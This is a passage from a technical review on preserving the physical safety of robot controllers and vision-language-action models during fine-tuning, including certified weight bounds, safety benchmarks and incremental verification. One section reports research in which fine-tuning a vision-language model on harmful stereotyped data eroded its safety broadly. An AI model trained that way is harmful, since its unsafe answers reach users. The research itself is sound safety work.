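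ShieldVLA uses the critic only during training. Nothing checks the VLA's commands once it controls a robot, so the method does not provide a safety filter, despite its name. Across five simulated tasks, its average success rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalizes expected harm. Tayal and Nambi also report a 57% lower safety cost, though the reductions in the five tasks average 47%. An episode counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a violation, and the highest success rate in any task was 68%.

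They then changed the colours and lighting without retraining the network. The figures are the average safety cost per episode, so lower is better:

| Simulated task | Familiar scenes | New colours | New lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a small wheeled robot | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Navigating indoors | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Fetching an object | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |

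ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA in every case, but its own cost rose in some conditions and fell in others. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic gives lower values to unfamiliar images and so steers the robot away from danger sooner. That can't explain these results, since the critic no longer influences the robot after training. The tests changed only the images. A heavier payload or a slippery floor could leave the images unchanged, and then nothing in the network's input would immediately show that its usual actions had become dangerous.

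### Carrying a guarantee to another system

Engineers often prove safety for a simple model and want to keep the result for a more complicated robot. Bousias and Pappas (2026), in *Towards X-embodiment safety*, construct a new barrier function by subtracting a margin from the old one:

h_new(x₂) = h_old(Π(x₂)) − φ(V)

For a state x₂ of the new robot, Π(x₂) is the closest matching state of the old model. V measures the distance between the two states, and φ turns it into a margin. The margin must grow fast enough with V to cover the remaining difference between the two systems' dynamics. Engineers also need a rule that translates the new robot's commands into commands for the old model so that V shrinks over time.

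Bousias and Pappas transferred a barrier function from a moving point to a simulated drone, which then flew between spherical obstacles without a collision. But they matched each state of the drone to a point with the same position and velocity, so V and the margin were always zero. The dynamics also matched exactly by construction, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when there is a real mismatch.

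Their proof also has a gap. It assumes that every command for the simple model meets the barrier condition, but a barrier function guarantees only that some command does. This matters for a drone, which has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, whereas a point can do so at once. AL-Sunni and colleagues added a separate barrier condition for tilt because thrust alone could not move their drone sideways when it was level. Anyone who transfers a barrier function therefore has to check that the new robot always has an allowed command. Bousias and Pappas say the main practical difficulty is constructing V and the translation rule.

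Another approach keeps the real robot close to the model for which engineers proved safety. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, treat the state as random and limit the Wasserstein distance W between the real distribution of states and the one that the model predicts:

W(real distribution, predicted distribution) < ρ at every moment

Engineers can calculate ρ before the robot runs. To stay within ρ, the controller has three additional parts. A predictor calculates how the state should change, an adaptation law estimates the unknown force from the prediction error, and a low-pass filter smooths this estimate before the controller uses it to cancel the force.

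Suppose the model predicts that the robot will always be at least 50 cm from an obstacle, and that ρ is 5 cm for the squared-error version of W. The probability that the real robot is touching the obstacle at a given moment is then at most (5/50)² = 1%. The probability of a collision at some point during the run can be higher than 1%, because the bound applies to each moment separately.

The result requires known limits on how fast the unknown effects can grow, and the model's trajectories must converge from different starting points. Any disturbance that the motors can't counteract must be too weak to destroy this convergence. The theory also sets no limit on the size of commands. On the wet floor, the tyres limit the braking force however hard the controller brakes, so a command that cancels the error in theory would not stop the robot in time.

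### What a filter leaves to check

A filter that blocks every dangerous command may reduce the need to re-verify an adapted controller. The barrier condition doesn't depend on how the controller works, so new controller weights need not invalidate the filter's guarantee, but a wrong model of the dynamics can. When Xiao and colleagues sent random commands to a simulated pendulum in wind, SafeDPA's filter kept the pendulum within the safe angle for every wind direction, while filters with a model trained for one wind direction failed in others.

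Engineers therefore have to check the filter's model in the target domain, for example by comparing its predictions with logged movements. They also have to check the sensors. The race car and the small drone received their positions from motion-capture cameras, which a warehouse robot won't have. A range sensor that reads 10 cm too long makes h 10 cm too high, even with a perfect friction estimate.

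Actuator limits need a separate check. In the simulated gate flights by AL-Sunni and colleagues, every collision under the three rival adaptive controllers came after the filter could find no allowed command near an obstacle. The program then sent the controller's original command to the motors. The controller's behavior therefore matters most when the filter has failed, and a controller that has learned to fly faster may cause such failures more often. Engineers should run the adapted controller with the filter in the new domain and record every step at which no allowed command exists, even if no collision follows.

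## What fine-tuning does to safe behaviour, and how updates can be constrained

A filter that corrects dangerous commands can hide the effects of fine-tuning. If training makes the controller choose such commands more often and the filter corrects them all, the robot still behaves safely until the filter fails. Engineers therefore also look for ways to preserve safe behaviour in the network itself while its weights change.

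### How new training overwrites old behaviour

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data. Each weight affects the network's output in many situations, but training adjusts the weights only to improve the output on the new data. The output in other situations changes as a side effect, and the training score doesn't measure that change.

Suppose that the braking robot's network chooses between "brake" and "drive on", and computes how far "brake" is ahead as

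lead = 2c + 2v − 5

where c is 1 if an obstacle is within 0.6 m and 0 otherwise, and v is the speed in m/s. The robot brakes when the lead is positive. At 2 m/s the lead is −1 in an empty aisle and +1 near an obstacle, so the robot behaves correctly in both.

A new building has long, empty aisles where the robot should drive at 3 m/s. At that speed, braking's lead over driving on is +1 even without an obstacle, so the robot brakes unnecessarily. Engineers fine-tune the network on recordings from these aisles, which lowers the weight on speed from 2 to 0.8. The lead at 3 m/s is now −2.6, and the robot drives on as they wanted. But when the robot meets an obstacle at 2 m/s, the lead is −1.4, so it fails to brake and hits the obstacle.

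Training never changed the weight on c, because c was 0 in every new recording. But the robot no longer braked for obstacles, because braking also depended on the weight on speed, which training did change.

Engineers could have prevented this by mixing old recordings of obstacles into the new data. That works if they still have the old data and know which situations to include. Otherwise, they can limit how the weights change.

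### A penalty on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change weights that mattered for the old task. Training minimizes

L_new(θ) + (λ/2)·Σ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the loss on the new task (lower when the reward is higher), θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance. It is the average, over data from the old task, of the squared derivative of the log-probability of the network's action with respect to that weight. A weight has a large Fᵢ if a small change in it would noticeably change the probabilities of the actions. The protection of important weights that Josifovski and colleagues used on their KUKA arm is a penalty of this kind.

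The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, but it never sets a limit. If the new task's loss falls by g for each unit that the weight moves, the weight settles where the two effects balance, at a distance of

g/(λFᵢ)

With λFᵢ = 100, a weight moves by 0.01 when g is 1 and by 0.05 when g is 5, so a strong enough reward can move it any distance. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out that safety can then degrade without limit. Engineers can raise λ, but they don't know in advance how large g will be, and a very large λ stops the network from learning the new task.

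Fᵢ is also an average over the old data, so rare situations count for little, as they do with fidelity. A weight that matters only in such situations, for example near people, gets low importance. Fᵢ depends on the probabilities of actions, not their consequences, so the penalty does not distinguish a switch between two harmless commands from a switch to a dangerous one.

### A certified box of weights

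SafeAdapt, the method that Anisimov and colleagues propose, replaces the penalty with a hard limit on each weight. It applies to controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions in a world with a finite number of states. It has four steps:

1. Engineers write a rule that labels an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state, such as "next to a hole, moving towards the hole is unsafe". A program applies the rule to every state and lists the critical states, which are those with at least one unsafe action.
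2. In each critical state, the program adds up the probabilities that the network gives to the safe actions. This sum is the state's safety score, and it must exceed a threshold everywhere. If it doesn't, the method stops, because the original controller does not qualify.
3. The program calculates how far each weight can move without any score falling to the threshold. The result is a range θᵢ* ± αᵢ for every weight, and the ranges together form a box.
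4. Engineers fine-tune the controller on the new task with any method that adjusts the weights step by step. After each update, the program clips every weight that has left its range back to the nearest end.

The threshold is M/(1+M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 0.75. When the safe actions have a total probability above 0.75, at least one of them has a probability above 0.25, while the unsafe action has less than 0.25. A robot that always takes the most probable action will therefore take a safe one.

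This test is stricter than necessary. If the only safe action has a probability of 25% and each of four unsafe actions has 18.75%, the controller chooses safely but fails the test. The threshold also gets closer to 1 as the number of safe actions grows.

A box contains infinitely many combinations of weights, so a program can't test them all. SafeAdapt instead uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each weight with its range and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit of the network could produce. The final ranges give a lower bound on each safety score. SafeAdapt then searches for the box with the largest volume among those that pass.

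The calculation is easy to follow for a network with one linear layer, where each action's value is the sum of the inputs multiplied by that action's weights. Suppose that in every critical state the absolute values of the inputs add up to at most 10, and that the best safe action leads every unsafe action by at least 0.5. If no weight moves by more than α, no action's value can change by more than 10α. In the worst case the safe action loses 10α and an unsafe one gains 10α, which shortens the lead by 20α. The safe action stays ahead as long as

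20α < 0.5, or α < 0.025

so each weight may move by just under 0.025. (SafeAdapt's own test uses probabilities, and its stricter threshold could make the box smaller.) With EWC, the weight in the earlier example moved by 0.05 when the reward was strong. Clipping would stop it at just under 0.025, and a stronger reward would make no difference.

The proof covers every setting of the weights in the box, so it holds for each intermediate controller during fine-tuning as well as the final one. This matters for a robot that learns while it works, like the KUKA arm that went through 40 controllers in its reaching task.

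### What happened on Frozen Lake

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid where a controller moves one square at a time towards a goal and must avoid holes in the ice. In the new task the holes are in different places, and one of the network's inputs indicates which task it is in. The figures are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds:

| Method | Old task: critical states with a safe choice | Old task: safe runs | Old task: reaches goal | New task: reaches goal |
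|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The controller mastered the new task with all three fine-tuning methods, so its performance there did not reveal the damage on the old task. After plain fine-tuning, it still chose safely in 88% of the critical states, which is consistent with one wrong choice in eight. But only 10% of its runs were safe, probably because the wrong choice was on its usual route.

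Ten seeds are too few to measure the gap between EWC and SafeAdapt precisely, but SafeAdapt's perfect safety score doesn't depend on the number of seeds, because its proof covers every critical state. The proof doesn't guarantee that the controller will reach its goal, and the controller reached the old goal in only 90% of runs.

In a second grid world, Poisoned Apple, a controller has to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. After fine-tuning, the controllers from every method still ran safely on the old task. But those updated with plain fine-tuning or EWC would have chosen an unsafe action in an average of 7% of the critical states. Their runs never reached those states, so testing from the usual starting position would not have revealed the problem. A robot that starts somewhere else might reach them. Controllers updated with SafeAdapt chose no unsafe actions in the critical states,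 and they performed as well as plain fine-tuning on the new task.

A further test on Frozen Lake used grids of up to 8 × 8. SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task at every size, though its performance on the new task dropped modestly at 8 × 8.

### Limits of the box

The guarantee covers only the old task. If the new lake has a hole where the old one had solid ice, a controller inside the box may walk into it. In the experiment, controllers learned to avoid the new holes from the reward alone, with no proof that they would. The tasks can also conflict, since the only safe move in the old world may be unsafe in the new one. In Frozen Lake, the network can choose a different move for each task because it receives the task as an input. A robot without such an input could not satisfy both tasks when they conflict.

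The labels cover only one step ahead and don't account for the distance a robot with momentum needs to stop, so they can mark every command as safe even when a collision is already unavoidable. Engineers would have to treat such states as unsafe, for instance by using a control barrier function. For future work, Anisimov and colleagues similarly suggest deriving the labels from a shield, a kind of safety filter.

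Scaling up is also difficult. A program can list every critical state on a small grid, but not every camera image that should make a robot stop. Interval bounds get looser with each layer, so the certified box is smaller for deeper networks. Tighter calculations, such as branch-and-bound proofs, could certify a larger box but would take longer.

Another option is to limit the change in the controller's action probabilities instead of its weights. Anisimov and colleagues describe an earlier method, SPoRt, that starts with a controller whose probability of breaking a safety rule has a known bound, then limits how much more likely the new controller may make any action. The limit applies at each step, so the allowed increases multiply. If each action can be at most 1.05 times as likely as before, a sequence of 100 actions can be up to 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times as likely. A 0.1% risk could then rise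 to 13%, and over 200 steps the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### Forgetting in vision-language-action models

As far as published work shows, no one has computed a certified box of this kind for a VLA, so the evidence about large models comes from tests. As *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes, developers usually train a vision-language model on images and text from the internet, then fine-tune it to imitate robot demonstrations. Engineers may fine-tune the resulting VLA again to adapt it to a new site, and each round of fine-tuning can make the network forget some of what it learned before.

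In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how the first fine-tuning affects general knowledge by comparing OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, with the vision-language model it was built from. On a test of reading text in images, the original model scored 42.5 and OpenVLA scored 0. Part of this drop may have occurred because OpenVLA learned to output robot actions and lost the ability to answer in words. Either way, a robot needs to be able to use written text to follow a warning label.

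Hancock and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two sets of training data. Many VLAs represent movements with symbols that the original model almost never used, so training has to change the weights a great deal. Their method, VLM2VLA, describes movements in ordinary language, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimetres". The original model already assigns these sentences a much higher probability than the rare symbols, so smaller changes to the weights should be enough.

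Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes these changes by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable values, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

VLM2VLA kept more than 85% of the original model's performance across the knowledge tests. Its score on reading text in images fell only from 68.9 to 64.9. But a version that replaced the digits in the movements with rare symbols scored 64.2, so LoRA seems to account for most of the retained knowledge, as Hancock and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary language made a bigger difference when a real arm had to use that knowledge. Asked to pick up the item above a picture of a cartoon character, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30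 trials and the version with rare symbols in 30%. The method is slow, taking a median of 6.1 s for each cycle of action generation, and it controls only the gripper's position, not its rotation.

### Narrow training and harmful answers

A fine-tuned model can keep its knowledge but lose its safe behaviour, and LoRA doesn't guarantee that it keeps either. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma3-4B, a vision-language model, on 1,500 examples of racially stereotyped answers to questions about faces. They then asked it unrelated questions, sampled three answers to each, and had another model rate how harmful the answers were from 0 to 100. For each question, they used only the score of the most harmful answer.

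| Model | Average score on questions with images |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.4 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 70.7 |
| After further fine-tuning on safe examples | 40.8 |
| After harmful fine-tuning, with activation steering | 50.4 |

The safe examples came from an unrelated subject because engineers may not know which data caused the damage. Activation steering changes the network's internal activity rather than its weights, by subtracting the typical difference between the damaged and original models. Both methods helped, but neither brought the score close to its original level.

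The damaged model scored 41.2 on questions without images. With a rank-8 LoRA correction, the smallest Gulati and Raval tested, the score on these questions stayed near the original level, but answers to questions with images were clearly worse. A model that has become unsafe for a robot with a camera could therefore pass a text-only test.

This is evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread widely, but it doesn't show that ordinary robot data would cause the same damage. Gulati and Raval chose harmful training data, studied mainly one model, and measured answers rather than movements. They cite earlier research in which harmless fine-tuning data also weakened the safety training of language models, but they didn't test whether recordings of, say, a robot packing boxes would do this to a VLA.

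### Robots that succeed unsafely

Researchers have mostly tested physical safety on models that were already fine-tuned. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety measurements to two sets of simulated tasks that normally record only success. It sets limits on eight kinds of behaviour and counts a run as unsafe if it breaks any limit that applies to the task. For example, the robot must not press against furniture with more than 200 N, push a bystander object more than 5 mm, or tilt what it carries by more than 15°. The tilt limit does not apply when the task requires tilting, such as putting a bottle in a wine rack.

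On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, 15 of the 18 models had an average success rate above 90% but were unsafe in 18–28% of their runs. Models with higher success rates were not always safer. A model called GR00T-N1.7 had a success rate 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, but only 72.0% of its runs were safe, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA. In RoboCasa-365, which simulates kitchens, 38–56% of the successful runs were unsafe, depending on the model.

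The limits are stand-ins for real harm. No people appear in the simulations, and moving a salt shaker by 6 mm would hardly matter in most kitchens. Fan and colleagues therefore also score the severity of each violation as

severity = min(1, (measured value − limit)/(severe value − limit))

For contact force, the limit is 200 N and the severe value is 400 N. A contact of 201 N has a severity of 0.005, and one of 500 N has a severity of 1. The safest model on LIBERO, VLA-Adapter, had an average severity of 0.104 over all runs. Since 18% of its runs were unsafe, those runs averaged about 0.58, so they were not all near misses. Fan and colleagues also found unsafe successes in a small test on a real arm.

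Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, found a similar result in 66 simulated scenarios where they had placed hazards such as hot cookware. Even the strongest models often completed tasks unsafely, and weaker models failed more dangerously. Changes to the scene or the camera image reduced safety much more than ordinary changes to the wording of the instruction did.

### Training on safety labels and varied demonstrations

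Fine-tuning can also make a model safer if the training includes information about safety. Fan and colleagues used their benchmark's safety labels to fine-tune π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA, with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred of two behaviours more likely and the other less likely. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs.

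This reduced unsafe runs by about 39%, but roughly one run in eleven was still unsafe. The labels and the final score use the same limits, so the result doesn't show whether the robot became safer in other ways. As with ShieldVLA's safety critic, the training alone doesn't check the model's commands once it controls a robot.

Engineers can also fine-tune only on safe demonstrations. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for 40 simulated tasks, with varied layouts, lighting, textures and camera positions. For each task, a person marked a few key positions, and a motion planner computed many different paths between them. Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned eight VLAs on these demonstrations.

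Cui and colleagues argue that varied training data leads to safer movement because the model learns to respond to obstacles instead of memorizing a path. To explore this, they removed all the obstacles from tasks where π0.5 had learned to steer around them. The model went straight to the target instead of repeating the detours from its training, which suggests that it had learned to respond to what it saw. But they describe the test as exploratory, and they did not compare π0.5 with a version trained on less varied data.

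With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of runs instead of 12.7%, and its success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3%. Collisions fell by only about a fifth with ten times as much data. The test procedure implies about 150 runs for each version, so the difference would be about four collisions and could be due to chance. The motion planner, which had access to the exact positions of objects, had no collisions.

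New layouts caused more problems than other changes. When Cui and colleagues moved the objects in the tabletop avoidance tasks, the success rate fell only slightly, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but collisions rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.

### Which results show the effect of fine-tuning

To show that fine-tuning changed a model's safety, researchers have to test the same model before and after. Only some of these studies do so:

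| Study | What it measured | Compared before and after fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Anisimov and colleagues | Safe choices and runs in grid worlds | Yes |
| Gulati and Raval | Harmful answers to questions | Yes |
| Hancock and colleagues | General knowledge | Yes, for OpenVLA and VLM2VLA |
| Fan and colleagues, main benchmark | Unsafe runs in simulation | No |
| Fan and colleagues, training on safety labels | Unsafe runs in simulation | Yes |
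| Cui and colleagues | Collisions in simulation | No, but compared two amounts of data |
| Lyu and colleagues | Unsafe runs and exposure to risk in simulation | No |

The 18–28% of unsafe runs on LIBERO therefore can't be attributed to fine-tuning, because the models might have been just as unsafe beforehand, or worse. None of these studies took a VLA that already worked at one site, fine-tuned it on ordinary recordings from another, and measured its physical safety on the old tasks before and after. Engineers who adapt a VLA this way would have to make that comparison themselves, which requires keeping a copy of the old weights.

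## Repeating the proof after a change

Most controllers have no certified box of weights like SafeAdapt's, and even such a box doesn't cover a new floor or building. In those cases engineers have to repeat the proof, and how much they must repeat depends on which step the change invalidated.

### Bounding the output of a small network

Suppose a small network sets the braking robot's speed v (in m/s) from its distance D to the nearest obstacle (in metres):

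v = ReLU(2.5D − 0.5) − ReLU(2.5D − 2.5)

One of the two hidden units, the ramp unit, switches on at 0.2 m and raises the speed with distance. The other, the cap unit, switches on at 1 m and cancels any further increase, so the robot never drives faster than 2 m/s.

Engineers want to prove that the network never commands more than 2.1 m/s at distances from 0 to 3 m. They can't test every distance, so a verification program passes the whole range through the network at once. The ramp unit's output lies between 0 and 7, and the cap unit's between 0 and 5, so v is at most 7 − 0 = 7 m/s. This bound is correct but too high to prove the 2.1 m/s limit, because it combines the ramp unit's output at 3 m with the cap unit's output below 1 m, and the robot can't be at both distances at once.

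The program therefore splits the problem into two cases:

- **Cap unit off (D up to 1 m).** The speed is the ramp unit's output, which is at most 2 m/s.
- **Cap unit on (D from 1 m).** Both units are on, so v = (2.5D − 0.5) − (2.5D − 2.5) = 2 m/s.

The bounds for both cases are below 2.1 m/s, which completes the proof after three bounding calculations. If either bound had still been too loose, the program would have split that case again. If it had found a distance at which the network exceeded the limit, it would have returned that distance as a counterexample. This procedure is called branch and bound.

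The program could also repeatedly halve the range of distances. On a piece of width w beyond 1 m, the simple bound is 2 + 2.5w, so the program would need 64 pieces to cover distances from 1 m to 3 m. Dividing the inputs this way is impractical for camera images with thousands of pixels. Splitting on units avoids that problem, but n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so the choice of which unit to split matters a great deal.

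### From outputs to reachable states

A limit on the speed command doesn't show that the robot stops in time. For that, the program has to combine the network with the dynamics. Suppose the robot receives a command every 0.1 s and reaches the commanded speed at once, so that

D_next = D − 0.1v

The robot starts between 1 m and 3 m from the obstacle and must always stay at least 0.2 m away. The two cases now give:

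- From 1 m to 3 m, D_next = D − 0.2, which lies between 0.8 m and 2.8 m.
- From 0.2 m to 1 m, D_next = 0.75D + 0.05, which lies between 0.2 m and 0.8 m.

If the robot starts a step between 0.2 m and 3 m away, it ends the step in that range, so it meets the requirement indefinitely. A robot that starts at 1 m is 0.80 m away after one step, then 0.65 m, then 0.54 m, and keeps approaching 0.2 m without passing it.

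A cruder calculation would have failed to prove that the robot never touches the obstacle. When the robot is between 0.2 m and 1 m away, its speed lies between 0 and 2 m/s. If the program kept only these two ranges, it would have to allow for a robot 0.2 m away driving at 2 m/s, which might touch the obstacle.

A real proof also has to cover the robot's positions between commands, which Kresse and colleagues enclose in a set they call a tube. It must account for the time the robot takes to change speed as well. On a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the brakes can make the largest speed change this controller commands, 0.5 m/s, within one step, so the simple model is a close approximation there.

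### What each change voids

Each change in the table leaves everything else as it was in the original proof.

| Change | Limit on the speed command | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning raises the top speed to 2.5 m/s | Void | Void |
| Friction falls to 0.2 | Holds | Void: the robot can hit the obstacle at 0.93 m/s |
| Range readings are 10 cm too long | Holds | Void: the robot approaches to 0.1 m |
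| The robot can start 5 m from an obstacle | Proved only up to 3 m | Proved only for starts up to 3 m |

When a controller's weights change, its old output bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold, and neither is anything engineers derived from them. The new controller may still be safe, but its safety has not been proved.

On the wet floor, the network is unchanged and still never commands more than 2.1 m/s. But the brakes can now lower the speed by only about 0.2 m/s per step when the controller commands a reduction of 0.5 m/s. Engineers can keep the output bounds and recompute the reachable states with a corrected model. The same applies to the faulty range sensor, as long as its readings stay within the input range used to compute the bounds.

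If the range of distances grows, the old proof still holds but does not cover the added distances. This network commands 2 m/s at any distance beyond 3 m, so extending the proof is trivial. But a trained network may behave quite differently just outside the verified range.

### Starting from the old splits

After a small change in the weights, the cases that made the old proof work will often work again. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN on this idea. The old proof leaves behind a tree of splits, with the whole input region at the root and a proved case at every leaf. IVAN uses the tree in four steps:

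1. Score each split by how much it tightened the bound in the old proof, taking whichever of its two halves improved less.
2. Remove the splits with low scores. One of the two branches below a removed split takes its place, and the other disappears.
3. Calculate bounds for the new network at every leaf of the smaller tree.
4. If the bound at a leaf is still too loose, split it further, with a preference for units that scored well in the old proof.

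To choose a unit in step 4, IVAN ranks them by

α·H + (1−α)·(H_old − θ)

where H is the verifier's usual estimate of how useful a split will be, H_old is the unit's average score in the old proof, θ is the threshold for a low score, and α sets the balance between the two.

In an example with two inputs and four hidden units, a proof from scratch took nine bounding calculations. Starting from the old leaves took five, and removing a poor split cut this to three. The saving for the braking network is smaller. If engineers round its weights and the cap unit's offset changes from 2.5 to 2.55, the top speed rises to 2.05 m/s. IVAN would check the two cases directly and skip the calculation for the whole range, because that calculation gave too loose a bound last time.

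IVAN reuses only the choice of cases from the old proof. It calculates every bound from the new weights, and the cases together cover the whole input region whatever the weights are. The new proof is therefore as strong as one made from scratch. The new network must have the same architecture as the old one, because the cases are split on particular units.

Ugare and colleagues also calculated how far the last layer's weights can move before the old splits might stop being enough. The limit is

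δ = m/(‖C‖·η)

where m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, ‖C‖ is the size of the weights that the requirement puts on the outputs, and η is the largest possible size of the last hidden layer's output. (Each size is the square root of a sum of squares.) In the braking network, m is 0.1, ‖C‖ is 1 and η is √(7² + 5²) ≈ 8.6, so δ is about 0.012. A larger change may also pass, but IVAN might have to add splits.

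In the main tests, Ugare and colleagues rounded the weights of five image classifiers to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, then proved that small changes to an image would not change the network's answer. The table gives the speed-up over a proof from scratch:

| Network | Units | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43× | 2.02× |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09× | 1.71× |
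| Objects, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52× | 1.78× |
| Objects, wide | 6,244 | 1.87× | 1.53× |
| Objects, deep | 6,756 | 3.21× | 1.25× |

They report an average speed-up of 2.4 times for these classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS-XU, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Hard proofs sped up the most, with the time for one dropping from 75.5 s to 1.7 s. Many easy proofs took slightly longer than before.

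IVAN's speed-up was smaller with the coarser rounding in every network. The old splits will probably help less after fine-tuning, because it is meant to change what a network does, while rounding is meant to preserve it. The classifier tests also covered only the networks' outputs, and a robot's reachable states still have to be recomputed afterwards.

### Reusing work on an unchanged network

Other methods save effort when engineers run many checks on one network. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) reuses work across inputs. A verifier passes a region of inputs through the network layer by layer. It also stores templates, which are sets of values at a given layer that it has already proved safe for the remaining layers. If the region's possible values at that layer all lie inside a template, the verifier can stop.

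They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with five layers of 100 units. They made templates by allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, then allowed a patch of 2 × 2 pixels to change completely. At the input, the patch changes don't fit inside the template's range because the patch pixels can change by more than 0.1. After one layer, though, 61% of the patch regions lay inside the template for the same image, and after five layers 83% did. In their wider experiments, the share of proofs that matched a template reached 95%.

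A template depends only on the layers after it, so it should stay valid if engineers fine-tune only the earlier layers. The verifier then has to check only whether the new values still fit inside it. Changing the later layers invalidates the template. Fischer and colleagues designed the method for many inputs to one fixed network, so its usefulness after fine-tuning is untested.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses facts about which combinations of unit states are impossible. In the braking network, the ramp unit is off only below 0.2 m and the cap unit is on only above 1 m, so "ramp off, cap on" cannot happen. The verifier records this combination as a conflict and skips every later case that contains it.

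Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a conflict carries over to a new question if the network is the same and the new question's input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie inside the old ones. One test used 491 questions that arose while other software trained a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking system. Whenever the verifier ran out of time, it cut the input region in two, and both halves inherited the conflicts. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84.1 s to 43.9 s, a speed-up of 1.9 times. The speed-up was 1.35 times in another test, which measured how much an image can change before a classifier's answer does.

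Conflicts can't be reused after fine-tuning, because each one depends on the old weights. If training moved the cap unit's threshold from 1 m to 0.1 m, "ramp off, cap on" would become possible between 0.1 m and 0.2 m. A verifier that still skipped this case could miss a violation there. Engineers can keep the conflicts if the only change is to restrict the robot to a smaller range of conditions. They can also collect new conflicts during the new network's proof and share them among the parts of that proof.

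### Confining safety to a small module

These savings are far too small to make a VLA verifiable. Even SmolVLA, a compact one, has a backbone of about 256 million weights. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore proposes FEARL, a design that divides the controller in two. A large network reads the images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers z, each between −1 and 1. Engineers verify only the second part, a small safety module with two layers of 32 units that chooses the robot's action based on z and readings s from dedicated sensors.

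Each safety rule forbids the module from choosing certain actions when s lies in a given region, whatever the value of z. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the large network interpreting the scene correctly.

Corsi and colleagues tested the design on two simulated robots and on a simple 2D task. The Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, used 11 LiDAR distances as its safety readings. It had five rules, one of which forbids driving forward when the three rays ahead all read 0.2 m or less. The four-legged Unitree GO2 used its position and heading instead, and had ten rules that stop it from walking outwards when it is within 2 m of the boundary.

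The verifier searches the module's input space for boxes where the rules hold. Because it relies partly on sampling, the result is statistical, with 99.99% confidence that the rules fail in at most 0.5% of the certified volume. Outside that volume, a safety filter checks each action and replaces any that breaks a rule.

| Simulated task | Certified volume | Verification time | Violations without filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
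|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D task | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stretch 2, custom network | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Stretch 2, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Unitree GO2 | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the filter, none of the test runs contained a violation. The certified volume was a poor predictor of how much the filter would lower the success rate. Of the two Stretch controllers, the SmolVLA version had the larger certified volume, but the filter lowered its success rate by 12 percentage points, compared with about two for the custom network.

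Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the Stretch controller, trained in simulation, on a real robot in a small room. Over 18 episodes with the filter, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the filter, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. This is encouraging, but with only 18 episodes, the true collision rate with the filter could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

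### When the module's certificate survives

Engineers who move a FEARL robot to a new site can fine-tune the large network and keep the module's certificate if they freeze the module's weights. A function at the end of the large network keeps every number in z between −1 and 1, and the proof already covers all values in that range.

Corsi and colleagues usually trained the module together with the large network, as they did for the 2D task and for SmolVLA. Fine-tuning both together would change the module and void its certificate, though verifying it again would take less than an hour on the tasks in the table. They did not test fine-tuning the large network with the module frozen, so we don't know how well such a robot would perform.

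Even with a frozen module, a new large network can change how often the robot breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues bound the violation rate by

ρ · d · V

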